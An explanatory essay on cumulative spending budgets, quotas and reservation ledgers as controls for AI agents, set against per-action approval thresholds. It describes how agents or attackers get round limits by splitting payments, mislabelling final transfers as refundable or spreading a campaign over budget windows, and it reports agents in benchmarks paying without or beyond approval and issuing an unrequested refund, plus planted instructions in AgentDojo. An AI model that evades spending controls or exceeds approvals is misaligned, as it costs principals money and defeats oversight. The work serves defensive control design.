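# Cumulative budgets and quotas in place of per-action approval thresholds for AI agents

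## Approval limits on single actions and how small actions pass beneath them

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools to query a database, send a message, change a file or pay a supplier. A user states a goal, and the model works out the steps and calls the tools one after another until it treats the goal as met. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but that most agents plan and act with some independence over several steps. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose money or systems it uses.

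Principals differ in how much they let an agent decide. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the role of the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. It treats that role as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, since a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action. Many agents in use do not have to consult the user this often. Browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, run with limited intervention, according to the AI Agent Index (2025), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents.

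A per-action approval threshold lets an agent take any single action up to a set size alone and requires the principal's approval above that size. IMDA's examples are payments above a predefined amount and purchases above an amount the user chooses. The threshold is a compromise between asking about everything and asking about nothing. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that people click "approve" by reflex when there are too many prompts, and that irreversible damage goes through when there are too few.

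In software, a per-action approval limit is a single comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a coded policy that looks up the largest value, in Indian rupees, that the agent may commit on its own for each class of action, and compares the current action's value with that limit. The comparison does not include earlier actions.

Suppose an agent needs its principal's approval for any payment above 100. It would need approval to pay a supplier 1,000 at once, but it could send the same amount in ten payments of 100 without asking. In general, an agent with a limit of *L* can move any total *T* without approval by splitting it into *T*/*L* payments, rounded up. Halving the limit only doubles the number of payments, and a program can make extra payments with almost no effort.

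An approval limit of zero would stop small actions from escaping review, and some designs come close to that. The policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sends every order, payment and deletion to review, whatever its value, because none of them can be reversed. Whether a principal can afford this depends on what the agent buys. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) measured a median payment of $0.007 among agents that pay for online services, and put the cost of one human review at about a dollar, 143 times as much. Their data came from six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments, so the figure describes one kind of customer. For a procurement agent that pays invoices of several thousand dollars, reviewing every payment is at least conceivable.

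In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) test in simulation an access-control design from their employer, Skilder. An operator asked a support agent for an immediate refund of $1,200, but the agent's role had a limit of $500 per call. The correct response was to refund nothing and pass the request to a human. Over 60 runs with six models, no refund above $500 went through, but in nine runs the agent issued a $500 refund that nobody had asked for. The paper reports no run in which the agent went on to refund the full sum, but a per-call limit would not prevent it from doing so through three refunds of $500, $500 and $200.

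Agents also break approval rules outright. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, each approval covers one action and one amount. Three of the four models paid without approval, or paid a different amount from the one approved, in 41 of the 188 attempts in which they carried out a financial action. The fourth, Grok, did so in none of its 67. Software that refuses to pay without a matching approval would stop all of those breaches, but not ten payments of 100 that each comply with the rule.

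### What counts as one action

The threshold rule depends on where one action ends and the next begins, but does not define this. A year's software licence can be paid for in one payment or twelve. An agent can delete a thousand files by running a script in one tool call or by making a separate call for each file.

Srivastava and Paul encountered this problem when they designed the records for their benchmark. Two payments toward one purchase look identical to two separate purchases of the same thing in amount, service and timing. Only an identifier that stays the same for every payment arising from one intention can distinguish them, so the researchers added one to each record. This works in a benchmark because the designers know what each simulated agent was trying to buy. In deployment, someone has to issue the identifiers, and if the agent does it, it can split one purchase into ten payments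 and give each a different identifier.

The agent usually also divides the work into actions. IMDA's framework defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide when and how to act, and gives the example of an agent that defines the steps of a workflow. So the more autonomy a principal grants, the more control the agent has over the actions to which the limit applies. This follows from setting a limit per action and letting the agent choose the actions, so I would not call it a loophole in any particular product.

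No particular product is at fault here: the gap follows from setting a limit per action and letting the agent choose the actions.

### Splitting on purpose and by accident

Splitting means using several small actions to do what would have needed approval as a single action. It can be accidental, or it can be deliberate, as when an agent, or someone who has manipulated it, divides a purchase to stay under the limit. Banks call the deliberate form structuring, and in the United States it is a crime to break up cash deposits to avoid a report to the authorities.

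Small actions can also add up by accident. An agent may reorder supplies as they run out, or pay again when a payment seems to have failed. Srivastava and Paul included the second case in their simulated traffic. In their simulation, 20.3% of payments fail, the agent retries 70% of the failures, and 65% of the retries lack the key that would mark them as repeats, so about nine payments in a hundred lead to a duplicate payment.

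Intent matters for blame and can also matter for detection. Srivastava and Paul gave a language model acting as a judge the sentence "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit", and the judge scored it 0.95 for evasion. A widely used scanner for jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its restrictions) scored the same sentence at zero. But an agent need not write such a sentence, and one that overspends by accident has no reason to. From the payments alone, Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged 53% of the structuring cases, along with 6.5% of honest sessions. The 53% is based on 30 cases and could be off by nearly 20 percentage points either way. The principal loses the same money whether the overspending is deliberate or accidental, which is a good argument for a control that adds up amounts regardless of motive.

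### Why a better check on single steps does not help

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in general terms. In a compositional policy violation, every step of a workflow works correctly and satisfies the policy for that step, but the run as a whole breaks the policy for the workflow. The paper works through illustrative cases, mostly from insurance, and reports no experiments, so it does not show how often such violations happen.

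The case closest to the ten payments is what Kurady and colleagues call a cumulative sum violation. A company lets a purchasing agent buy office supplies but requires approval for any single purchase above $100 and caps total spending at $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90 in one day. None needs approval, but together they come to $270, which exceeds the daily cap, and no part of the system adds them up.

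Kurady and colleagues argue that single-step checks would miss this however accurate they became, and the example supports them. The third purchase would be allowed on a day with no other purchases, but it breaks the daily rule on a day with two earlier ones. A check whose only input is the purchase must give the same answer on both days, so it is wrong on one of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, finds the same gap in payment systems. It describes authorisation as a "local validity filter" whose rules limit the amount and recipient of each transaction but not cumulative spending.

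In threshold laundering, another of the paper's types, the system checks the right quantity but does so too early. For example, an insurer refers any account with more than $250,000 of losses in five years to a manager. The first document shows $210,000 of losses, so the account passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000, but the system does not repeat the check and issues a quote without referral.

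Kurady and colleagues accept that running the check last works for a single quantity, but they argue that it fails once a workflow limits several quantities that become final at different steps. A late check that carries forward the total from earlier steps already checks the whole run.

A similar but simpler problem arises when an agent works from an out-of-date limit. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a procurement agent reads its $20,000 limit once, at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. The principal then cuts the limit to $10,000, and the agent closes the deal above the new limit. Kurady and colleagues class such stale data as an ordinary defect, and rechecking the limit before signing would fix it.

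Two further types in the taxonomy have less to do with totals:

- **Authority creep.** An insurer escalates any account with three or more material exceptions. An account starts with four, and successive steps correct one, match another to an existing record and judge a third immaterial. The final count is one, and the account never reaches the person entitled to decide.
- **Context collapse.** A chain of summaries, each faithful to the one before, drops four of the five facts that argued for referral before the underwriter reads the file.

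A running total would fix neither problem, and authority creep could make the total itself unreliable. If the agent can reclassify what counts toward the total, the result will be too low even though the arithmetic is correct.

Fixing threshold laundering requires running the existing check again on the final amount, while fixing a cumulative sum violation requires adding a new check and storing a total for it to use.

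### The cumulative budget and its settings

Whether small actions can add up unnoticed by a per-action check depends on what the check can read. A check at the moment of payment can enforce a daily spending limit if its input includes the day's spending so far. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a policy in which one line compares the action's value with a limit and another adds that value to what the session has already spent.

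A cumulative budget caps the running total of some quantity over a stated scope and window. If *S* is the total so far, *c* is the next action's charge against the budget, and *B* is the cap, the agent may proceed without approval only if *S* + *c* ≤ *B*. With a cap of $250, two purchases of $90 pass, but a third does not because it would bring the total to $270.

A budget can replace a per-action threshold or supplement it. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol for authorising transactions, gives the example of a company that lets its procurement agent make cloud-service payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a month in total. A payment of $3,800 is within the per-transaction limit. Six such payments in a month total $22,800, and a seventh would exceed the monthly cap.

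Such a budget needs a unit, size, scope and window. The unit is the quantity that the total measures. Money is the obvious unit. *Concordat* (2026), software for running agents, also counts tool calls and tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, adds the number of changes an agent makes to the system. A budget measured as a count is usually called a quota. The size is the cap itself, $25,000 in the procurement example, and is the most the principal will risk before the agent has to ask again.

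A budget's scope is the set of actions, sessions, agents or accounts whose charges go into one total. It has to match something the system records. In Srivastava and Paul's production data, every payment carried an identifier for the agent but only 0.47% carried one for the session, so a per-session budget could have counted almost none of the payments. Scope also determines what a total leaves out. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty purchasing agents that each stay within their own limit but together overdraw a shared one 2.4 times.

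The window is the period over which charges add up. The reset is the event, either a scheduled time or an approval, that makes spent budget available again. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, checks each request against rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, and sends any request that no policy permits to a human.

If the ten payments of 100 fall under a budget of 500 a day, the sixth payment needs approval, and the agent can no longer gain anything that day by making its payments smaller. But it can still pay 500 today and 500 tomorrow without approval, and two agents with separate budgets can pay the full 1,000 in one afternoon. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own detector, which cannot calculate the right total when one entity appears under several identities or accounts. Splitting may therefore still get around a cumulative budget, depending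 on whose actions the budget covers and when it resets.

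## Why a running total removes the gain from splitting, and on what conditions

A daily budget of 500 blocks the sixth payment of 100 or the fifty-first payment of 10, in both cases after the agent has spent 500. Payment size makes no difference because the cap applies to total spending, which is recorded in a ledger kept outside the agent, and splitting a payment does not change the total.

The argument depends on how the ledger charges for each action. Let *c*(*a*) be the charge for action *a*, and *c*(*a* + *b*) the charge for one action that does the work of *a* and *b* together. Dividing an action leaves the total unchanged if the charge is additive:

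*c*(*a* + *b*) = *c*(*a*) + *c*(*b*)

An agent can save budget by splitting an action if the whole uses more budget than its parts combined, or by combining several actions into one if the whole uses less. Money spent is additive, since one payment of 100 uses as much budget as two payments of 50. A charge that depends only on an amount and never falls as the amount rises is additive only if it is a fixed rate, such as one unit of budget per dollar.

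A per-action approval threshold can be treated as an extreme case of a charge that favours splitting. The charge is zero for any payment up to the limit and more than the agent has for any larger payment.

Economists have studied the same condition in bankruptcy, where a creditor might divide one claim among several fictitious creditors to recover more. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) recounts O'Neill's 1982 proof that, under a few conditions such as treating identical claims alike, paying every creditor the same fraction of their claim is the only rule that removes any gain from splitting or merging claims. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) reaches a similar result for rules that cut back traders' positions, where a trader could divide one account into several. Among the rules it characterises, only the proportional one prevents traders from gaining by splitting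 or merging accounts.

### What splitting can still gain

Splitting keeps a small advantage even with an additive charge. Under a cap of 250, an agent that makes purchases of 90 has to stop with 70 unused, while one that makes purchases of 10 can use all 250. An agent making equal purchases of size *s* from a budget *B* can spend *s* × ⌊*B*/*s*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The unused remainder is smaller than one purchase, and the agent can't exceed *B* whatever the value of *s*. The principal has already agreed to risk 250, so it has little reason to mind if the agent spends the last 70.

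Splitting matters more when the whole purchase exceeds what remains in the budget. The budget blocks a single payment of 400, but an agent that divides the payment can send 250 before reaching the limit. This does little harm if the company receives 250 worth of office supplies, but if somebody has tricked the agent into paying them, that person gets 250 instead of nothing. A cumulative budget therefore limits the gain from splitting to what remains in it, and a principal should choose the budget's size with that loss in mind.

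### Free small actions bring splitting back

A cumulative budget does not prevent splitting if it exempts small actions. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tests a system that charges each agent action against a reserve, much as an insurer sets money aside for a possible claim. One version charged nothing for coupons up to a set amount. It blocked a $500 refund, which carried a charge of 675 against a budget of 500, but released ten $50 coupons, which also totaled $500 but carried no charge.

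Chen closed this gap by basing the charge on the customer's running total. If a customer has received *E* dollars so far, the charge to date is

Φ(*E*) = 1.5 × max(*E* − 50, 0)

and each new coupon costs the amount by which it raises Φ. The first coupon takes *E* from 0 to 50 and costs nothing. Each of the other nine costs 75, so the ten together cost 675, exactly as much as the single refund.

The method does not depend on a particular formula for Φ, the function of the running total that sets the charges. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof. An action that moves the running total from *E*₀ to *E*₁ is charged Φ(*E*₁) − Φ(*E*₀), and the next is charged Φ(*E*₂) − Φ(*E*₁). When the ledger adds the two charges, Φ(*E*₁) cancels. After any number of steps, the total charge is the last value of Φ minus the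 first, so reaching the same running total in more steps does not change the charge.

A principal who considers the second $500 paid to a customer riskier than the first can charge more per dollar as the running total rises and still give the agent no reason to split a payment. Applying the same rising charge to each action separately would let the agent reduce its total charge by splitting.

A running total removes the gain from splitting only if all the agent's actions count toward the same total. An agent that can open a second session with its own total starts again from zero, and Chen leaves that problem to the choice of scope and window.

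Charging by the running total would still have let seven of the ten coupons through, because their combined charge is 450 and only the eighth would exceed the budget of 500. Chen therefore has the system calculate the charge for the whole set before releasing any coupon, which blocks all ten. This requires the system to know that the ten belong together, and an agent that issues them one at a time doesn't have to reveal that. Chen checked the rule on a prepared test case with an in-memory ledger. The test is enough to show that the arithmetic works, but it is weak evidence of how the rule would handle an agent that spreads its coupons over an afternoon.

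### Quotas on the number of actions reward bundling

A quota counts each action as one unit, whatever its size. Combining two actions into one saves a unit, so an agent short of quota does best to put as much as it can into every action.

Agents that can write programs can easily fit many actions into one call. Many can run commands and scripts through a text interface called a shell. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a script that loops through dozens of records and updates a field in each, within one tool call. An agent restricted to simple requests would make a separate call for each record. A quota of 20 calls would stop that agent after 20 records but might never stop the one with the script, even though a mistake in the script would do more damage.

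A designer can count individual commands instead of the model's turns. *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models divide a shared budget among problems, does this, so an agent that issues five counted commands in one turn uses five units. Commands that fail or time out also count. But a command that runs a long program still uses only one unit.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares shell access with programmatic tool calling, in which the agent writes a program that can act only by calling functions from a fixed set, but can call them in a loop. A quota could work well for such programs because the software could count every function call inside the loop.

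GitHub, the code-hosting service, faced the same problem. One of its interfaces, GraphQL, lets a program ask for many nested items in a single request. *Resource limitations*, an older page of GitHub's documentation, explains that one complex GraphQL call can replace thousands of calls to its other interface and may put just as much load on GitHub's servers. GitHub therefore scores each query in points that depend partly on how many items it requests, and allows users 5,000 points an hour, according to *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API*. The equivalent for an agent that edits a database would be to count each changed record against its budget.

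Scoring actions does not help against bundling several actions into one call if the score has a maximum. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo's proposal for governing military AI agents, gives each tool call an irreversibility score. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting a weapons release authorisation scores 1. The agent adds up its scores and must pause for human re-authorisation once the sum reaches the commander's budget. Sahoo wants the score to reflect how much an action affects, but no call can score above 1, so a call that transmitted two authorisations would add no more to the sum than a call that transmitted one.

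A quota caps the total when each action also has a limit. For example, five payments of at most 100 each cannot exceed 500 in total. This combination is cruder than a budget in money, because five payments of 2 also use up the quota.

### A simulated fleet of purchasing agents

Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, tested a cumulative budget in simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget*. They borrow the name from Sahoo but use a different rule for how much of the budget each order uses up. The amount depends on how much money the company would probably lose on the order after any refund, cancellation or other recovery. A cancelled draft, a completed order and a signed long-term contract therefore use up different amounts of the budget, even if all three are for the same sum.

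The simulated company has 50 purchasing agents, each in charge of one product line. An agent may place any order up to $50,000 alone, subject to a limit on how often it orders. The company tolerates $250,000 of unrecovered losses over a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps. Each agent normally has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step. An alert about rising supplier prices increases that chance to 5% for 50 steps. On average, the agents propose about 24 orders in the calm part of the day and 125 during the alert. The median order is about $15,000, and the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average.

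In one version of the simulation, only the limits on each agent applied. In the other, a shared ledger charged every order 52% of its value and blocked any order that would take the day's total past $250,000. In 95% of cases, an order loses less than 52% of its value. The researchers ran the simulation 300 times and counted a run as overdrawn if unapproved losses exceeded $250,000.

All 300 runs with only the individual limits overdrew, and losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. None of the runs with the shared budget overdrew, which puts the probability of an overdraw below 1.3% at the usual level of confidence. Losses under the budget averaged 0.48 times the tolerance because the ledger sets aside 52% of each order and the company loses 25% on average, so a full ledger corresponds to losses of 25/52 of the cap. The budget allows about $480,000 of orders, on which the company loses about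 $120,000.

The gap between individual limits and a shared budget grows with the number of agents. With individual limits, losses stayed within the tolerance for ten agents, but reached 9.7 times the tolerance for two hundred agents and 48 times for a thousand. With the shared budget, losses stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every size.

The figure of 48 is less remarkable than it looks because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the tolerance at $250,000 while they increased the number of agents. Losses therefore rose in proportion, from 2.4 with 50 agents to 48 with a thousand. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would presumably tolerate larger losses than it did with ten. And to keep a thousand agents within $250,000, the budget has to block about 99% of what they propose by value. The comparison still shows that limits on individual agents don't cap the total, since each added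 agent has its own allowance.

#### The splitting test

The simulation also included an attacker who controls some of the agents and tries to move $1.5 million by splitting it into orders below the $50,000 limit. Without the shared budget, the whole sum went through, and losses rose from 2.4 to 3.9 times the tolerance. This increase matches the prices, at which the company would lose a quarter of the $1.5 million, or $375,000, which is 1.5 times the tolerance.

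With the shared budget, the attacker moved $459,000. Splitting the sum into smaller pieces did not help, as the argument predicts, because the charge is additive. The ledger charges 52% of the value whether it arrives in thirty pieces or three hundred.

But $459,000 is nearly all of the $480,000 that the budget could admit in a day, so little was left for the honest agents. A single order for $1.5 million would have carried a charge of $780,000, and the budget would have refused it, so splitting still gained the attacker $459,000. The budget prevented about 70% of the theft. To prevent more, the company would need a smaller budget or a separate share for each agent.

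#### Stopping after the loss instead

A circuit breaker is a simpler way to use a total. It halts all the agents once losses reach the tolerance. In a simulation where the breaker received loss data immediately, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, which many companies would accept. When the data arrived 50 steps late, losses ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as bad as with no shared control, because the alert lasts only 50 steps and most of the orders had already gone out.

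The difference arises because a budget sets the charge aside before an order goes out, while the breaker can respond only after the loss has happened. For purchases whose true cost appears weeks later, through a returned shipment or a disputed invoice, the delay is probably longer than 50 steps in a day of 1,000.

### What happens when the charges are wrong

The shared budget was never overdrawn in 300 runs, largely because the simulation draws losses from a known probability distribution and sets the 52% charge from the same distribution. At the median order size, a full budget covers around thirty orders. To overdraw it, those orders would together have to lose more than twice the expected amount, which is very unlikely when each order's loss is independent. The result therefore confirms that the ledger adds correctly and that a generous charge leaves a margin. It does not show that anyone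 could set the charge for a real order this well, or that real alerts come as often or last as long as the simulated one.

A simulation is better suited to showing how much harm a particular error does, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler introduced several.

| Condition | Share of runs overdrawn |
|---|---|
| Correct charges, budget equal to the tolerance | 0% |
| Correct charges, budget twice the tolerance | up to 33% |
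| Charges set at half the correct level | 32% |
| Attackers' final transfers declared as refundable | 77% |
| Alert cuts average recovery from 75% to 25%, charges unchanged | 59% |
| Same alert, charges corrected after 5 steps | 39% |
| Individual limits only | 100% |

Halving the charges has almost the same effect as doubling the budget, because in both cases the agents can place twice as many orders. But a company chooses a large budget knowingly, while charges that are too low produce no warning. The ledger still shows the agents within the cap as losses exceed it. Charges that are too high show up at once as refused work. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed value went through. Because this error is easy to notice, a company has good reason to overcharge when in doubt, but it would soon abandon a system that refused this much work.

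#### Misdeclared types

In the test with misdeclared types, the attackers labelled final transfers as refundable. A refundable transfer carries a lower charge, so the same budget admitted $1.0 million instead of $459,000. This gain came from the false labels. The charge was still additive, so splitting transfers into more pieces gained the attackers nothing.

The proposed design tries to prevent this by having a registry, rather than the agent, label each action. The registry identifies an action's type from the tool it uses, the form of the request and, later, the receipt. If the registry cannot identify the type, the ledger counts the action as the possible type that uses the most budget. The 77% figure applies if the registry misidentifies the action.

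Chen shows how that can happen. His system charged 1,000 for deleting a database table, so a budget of 500 would block it. But when the deletion arrived as raw text in SQL, the standard database language, a simple version of the system classified it as an ordinary external message, charged 230 and let it run. A stricter version detected the command in the text and charged the full 1,000. Chen states that this version covers only the SQL patterns in his test, not database security in general.

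#### Losses that rise together

The other failure occurs when losses share a cause. The simulated alert makes many agents buy at once, and in this test it also makes the orders harder to undo, perhaps because every supplier is receiving the same requests. The ledger counts 52% of an order's value against the cap, but the average loss is then 75%. In 59% of runs, losses exceeded the tolerance while the ledger's total stayed under its cap.

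Correcting the charges during the alert helps only if it happens almost immediately. A correction after five steps still left 39% of runs overdrawn, and a correction after ten steps was no better than no correction. Most of the damage occurs at the start, when the budget still has room.

Under the additivity condition, fixed charges add up, which makes splitting pointless but misstates the risk when a hundred orders made together are worse than a hundred made separately. Charging by the running total, as in Chen's proof, would let the charge rise as orders accumulate without giving an agent a reason to split. It would not have solved the problem in this test unless the formula already reflected the effect of an alert. The proof assumes that the loss depends only on the running total and some outside information that splitting cannot change. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call setting charges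 that account for dependence between actions the central open problem.

### What the budget costs in refused work

A budget equal to the tolerance admitted all the ordinary orders before the alert and 14% of those during it. Half that budget still admitted 93% of the ordinary orders. The worst effect came after the alert, when routine orders had to wait for the budget to refill because the burst had used up that day's amount.

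Charging by type recovered some of this lost work. On a mix of refundable and final purchases, the ledger admitted 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value, and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that used a single rate for all purchases. The advantage fell to 1.2 times as the types became more alike. A company whose agents make only one type of purchase would gain little from charging by type, and a plain spending cap would be easier to check.

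Four further tests, also of 300 runs each, changed who could use the budget or when:

- **A share for each agent.** With each agent limited to 5% of the budget, the splitting attacker moved $200,000 instead of $459,000. The company's overall limit held even with 40 agents working together.
- **A sub-budget for each workflow.** When one workflow went rogue and all workflows drew on the same ledger, an innocent workflow completed 48% of its work. With a sub-budget of 60% of the total, it completed 89%.
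- **A refill in each window.** An attacker spread a campaign over three windows, and the budget refilled at the start of each one. The attacker got 72% of the campaign through. A single budget of 1.5 times the tolerance for the whole period was no good alternative, as it either brought work to a halt or made no difference.
- **Re-authorisation.** An approver who could authorise up to 50 further orders per window brought work after the alert back to 93% of normal, at the price of $75,000 in additional exposure.

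The refill result is the most troubling for anyone who hopes that a budget ends splitting. The attacker could not gain by making orders smaller within one window, but did gain across three windows by delaying them to later windows. Most of the campaign succeeded without exceeding the limit in any window. None of this counts as an overdraw, because the simulated tolerance applies to each window separately.

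The re-authorisation result also depends on how an overdraw is defined. Losses that somebody approved do not count toward an overdraw, so a simulated approver could agree to everything without causing one. The 93% shows that approval gets work moving again. The simulation does not test whether a person faced with 50 requests would catch the bad ones.

The bookkeeping takes little time and memory. On a single machine, setting aside a charge and confirming it across three levels of budget took 2.6 microseconds at the median and used 240 bytes of memory, and 32 concurrent threads completed a few hundred thousand such operations a second. These figures exclude the work of saving the ledger to disk and keeping several machines in agreement, which a deployed budget would need.

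The researchers also say that the simulation overstates how much work a budget blocks, because it doesn't restore the budget when an order is refunded. They say it overstates how safe the budget is as well, because it uses constructed prices.

### Whether agents in the same situation act alike

The simulation assumes that one alert sets off many agents together. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. τ-bench has agents handle simulated customer requests in settings such as retail and air travel. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read. The researchers counted a tool call as an external effect if it paid, refunded, deleted, updated, sent or created something. These made up 22% of all calls, and each agent's few external effects usually came near the end of its run.

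For τ-bench, they took 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times and treated the attempts at each task as a fleet facing the same situation. They compared how often those attempts led to the same external effect with how often they did so after the link between task and effect was shuffled. The agreement was far above chance, by as much as 198 standard deviations. In AgentDojo, they looked at 35 planted instructions, each of which agents had met in at least 20 runs while working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that met the same instruction produced the same external effect, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

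The AgentDojo result is more worrying than the τ-bench result. A τ-bench task usually has a correct outcome, so high agreement there partly measures whether agents can do the job. If the customer is owed a refund, every competent agent will issue one. In AgentDojo, the agents had different jobs and still did the same thing after reading the same text. An attacker who can reach a document that a whole fleet reads may therefore not need to compromise the agents one by one.

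Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that correlated effects are the common case. The traces support this for which action agents choose, so a company that runs fifty copies of a model on one supplier's price feed should expect many of them to order when the price moves. But the benchmarks do not measure how closely in time agents would act in deployment or how much of the money a company could recover, and the finding that 59% of runs overdrew during the alert depends on both.

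## Keeping the total: reserving, confirming and cancelling

A cumulative budget only works if the total is correct whenever the software checks it. The simplest way to enforce one is to read the balance, act if enough is left, and then subtract what the action used. This works as long as the agent takes one action at a time.

Suppose an agent has 100 left in its budget and makes two calls of 80 in parallel. Both checks read a balance of 100 because neither call has subtracted anything yet, so both go ahead and the agent spends 160. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on the order in which overlapping steps finish.

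A race also lets an agent exceed the budget by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. If it sends ten payments of 100 at once, all ten checks read the same balance of 100 and all ten payments pass. While the payments overlap, the budget works like a per-action limit of 100.

Agents are prone to races because a call to a language model can take seconds and an agent often starts several at once. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the problem with live calls to a commercial model. Three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each sub-agent made one call that cost 23 units. The program checked the balance before each call and recorded the cost after it. In all 30 trials, all three calls passed the check and together spent 69 units. Khan had set the model to answer almost identically every time, so the trials are close to one result repeated,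 but one result is enough to show that the race exists. The same program stayed within budget when the cap was 69 or more, so a developer who tested it with a generous cap would not have noticed the fault.

### The cycle step by step

To prevent the race, the ledger sets the money aside before the agent acts. For each budget *B*, it keeps the amount already spent, *S*, and the amount held for actions still in progress, *H*. An action that could cost up to *m* then goes through these steps:

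1. Reserve. The ledger checks that *S* + *H* + *m* ≤ *B* for the agent, for its workflow and for the whole organisation. If all three have room, it adds *m* to each *H* and saves a record of the reservation. If any of them lacks room, it changes nothing and refuses the action. The whole step is atomic, which means that no other request can come in between the check and the update.
2. Act. The software sends the payment or makes the call.
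3. Confirm. When the true cost *c* arrives, the ledger subtracts *m* from each *H* and adds *c* to each *S*.
4. Cancel. If the action certainly did not happen, the ledger subtracts *m* from each *H* and leaves *S* alone.

With 100 left, reserving 80 for the first call leaves 20 available, so the ledger rejects the second. If the first call turns out to cost 65, confirming it returns the unused 15, leaving 35 available.

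The software has to update the three ledgers together. Suppose the agent has 200 left, its workflow 150 and the organisation 100. A call of 120 fits the first two budgets but not the organisation's. If the software updated the ledgers one after another, it could leave 120 reserved in the agent's and workflow's ledgers for a call that never ran, and might then refuse other work.

Khan also ran the three calls with a lock and a reservation of 31 each. The ledger admitted one call and refused the other two, because two reservations would have come to 62, over the cap of 60. The admitted call cost 23, which left 37, so a program that waited and retried could have made a second call. Khan's software library makes code with this race fail to compile. This helps programmers who would otherwise forget the lock, but the locked version kept to the cap just as well.

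### Escrow in databases

Database designers solved the same problem decades ago. They usually prevented races by locking a record so that only one transaction could use it until that transaction finished. This is tolerable for a fraction of a second, but not while a customer decides what to do. In 1986, *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil) proposed locking an amount instead of the record. For example, a transaction can put 50 items of stock in escrow while other transactions use the rest. When the transaction completes, any unused items return to stock. If it aborts, all 50 return.

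O'Neil credits two earlier methods. Dieter Gawlick's Fast Path checked the quantity when a transaction requested it and again when the transaction finished, so a transaction could pass the first check and fail the second. Andreas Reuter's method guaranteed when the request was made that the update would not fail later. O'Neil added a journal of reservations so that the database could rebuild them after a crash.

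The method tracks the lowest and highest values that the stock could reach, depending on which open transactions go through. O'Neil works through an example that starts with 100 items:

| Event | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| First transaction reserves 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Second transaction reserves 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Third transaction plans to return 30 | 30 | 130 |
| First transaction completes | 30 | 80 |
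| Second transaction aborts | 50 | 80 |
| Third transaction completes | 80 | 80 |

The database tests each new withdrawal against the lowest value, so the stock cannot fall below its limit, whichever transactions complete or abort. For an agent's budget, the lowest value is *B* − *S* − *H*.

O'Neil wanted an order clerk to be able to quote a price and hold the goods while the customer decided. An agent waiting for a person's approval similarly needs to reserve part of the budget, because other agents may otherwise use it up before the person agrees.

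### Costs known only afterwards

A supplier's invoice states its amount in advance, but a call to a language model does not. Providers charge for each token the model reads and writes, and nobody knows the length of the answer until the model has finished. The caller can set a limit on the answer, though, which gives a maximum to reserve:

*m* = input tokens × input price + output limit × output price

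*Concordat* also lowers the output limit of each response to the number of tokens left in the budget.

The input needs an estimate too. Khan estimates it from the length of the request in bytes and doubles the result for Anthropic's models. Doubling leaves little margin, because the undoubled estimate was too low by a factor of 1.88 in the worst case, a request with complicated tool descriptions.

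Reserving the maximum cost of each call ties up money that the call may not spend. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's standard method reserved 6.2 times the true cost on average (median 2.5). The excess does little harm when calls run one at a time, because each confirmation returns it, but it matters when many calls overlap or the budget is nearly empty. In a test on a working agent framework with a cap of five cents, the program completed 22 of 40 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. It reserved about 1.04 cents per task, but the average task cost about 0.18 cents, so it stopped with 0.96 cents left, enough for roughly five more tasks. Exact token counts almost eliminated the excess but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call.

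The method fails when an action can cost more than the maximum reserved for it. Some models generate many hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and providers bill for these tokens even though the output limit doesn't cover them. Khan reports that first estimates for such models can be wrong by a factor of ten, and recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control. If an action costs more than its reservation, the ledger should record the full amount, even if this takes *S* past *B*. Recording only the reservation would let the agent spend the difference again.

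Some software skips the reservation and adds up costs after each call. In Khan's tests, two such tools, one of them the LiteLLM proxy, admitted one call that exceeded the cap before refusing the next. Many principals could accept this when calls are cheap and made one at a time. But if fifty calls run in parallel, all fifty can go out before the first cost is recorded, and late billing data lengthens that delay.

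### When the outcome is unknown

Whether to confirm or cancel a reservation depends on whether the action happened, and the software can't always determine that. For example, a program can crash after a supplier has taken the payment but before the reply arrives. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer between agents and their tools that handles this case.

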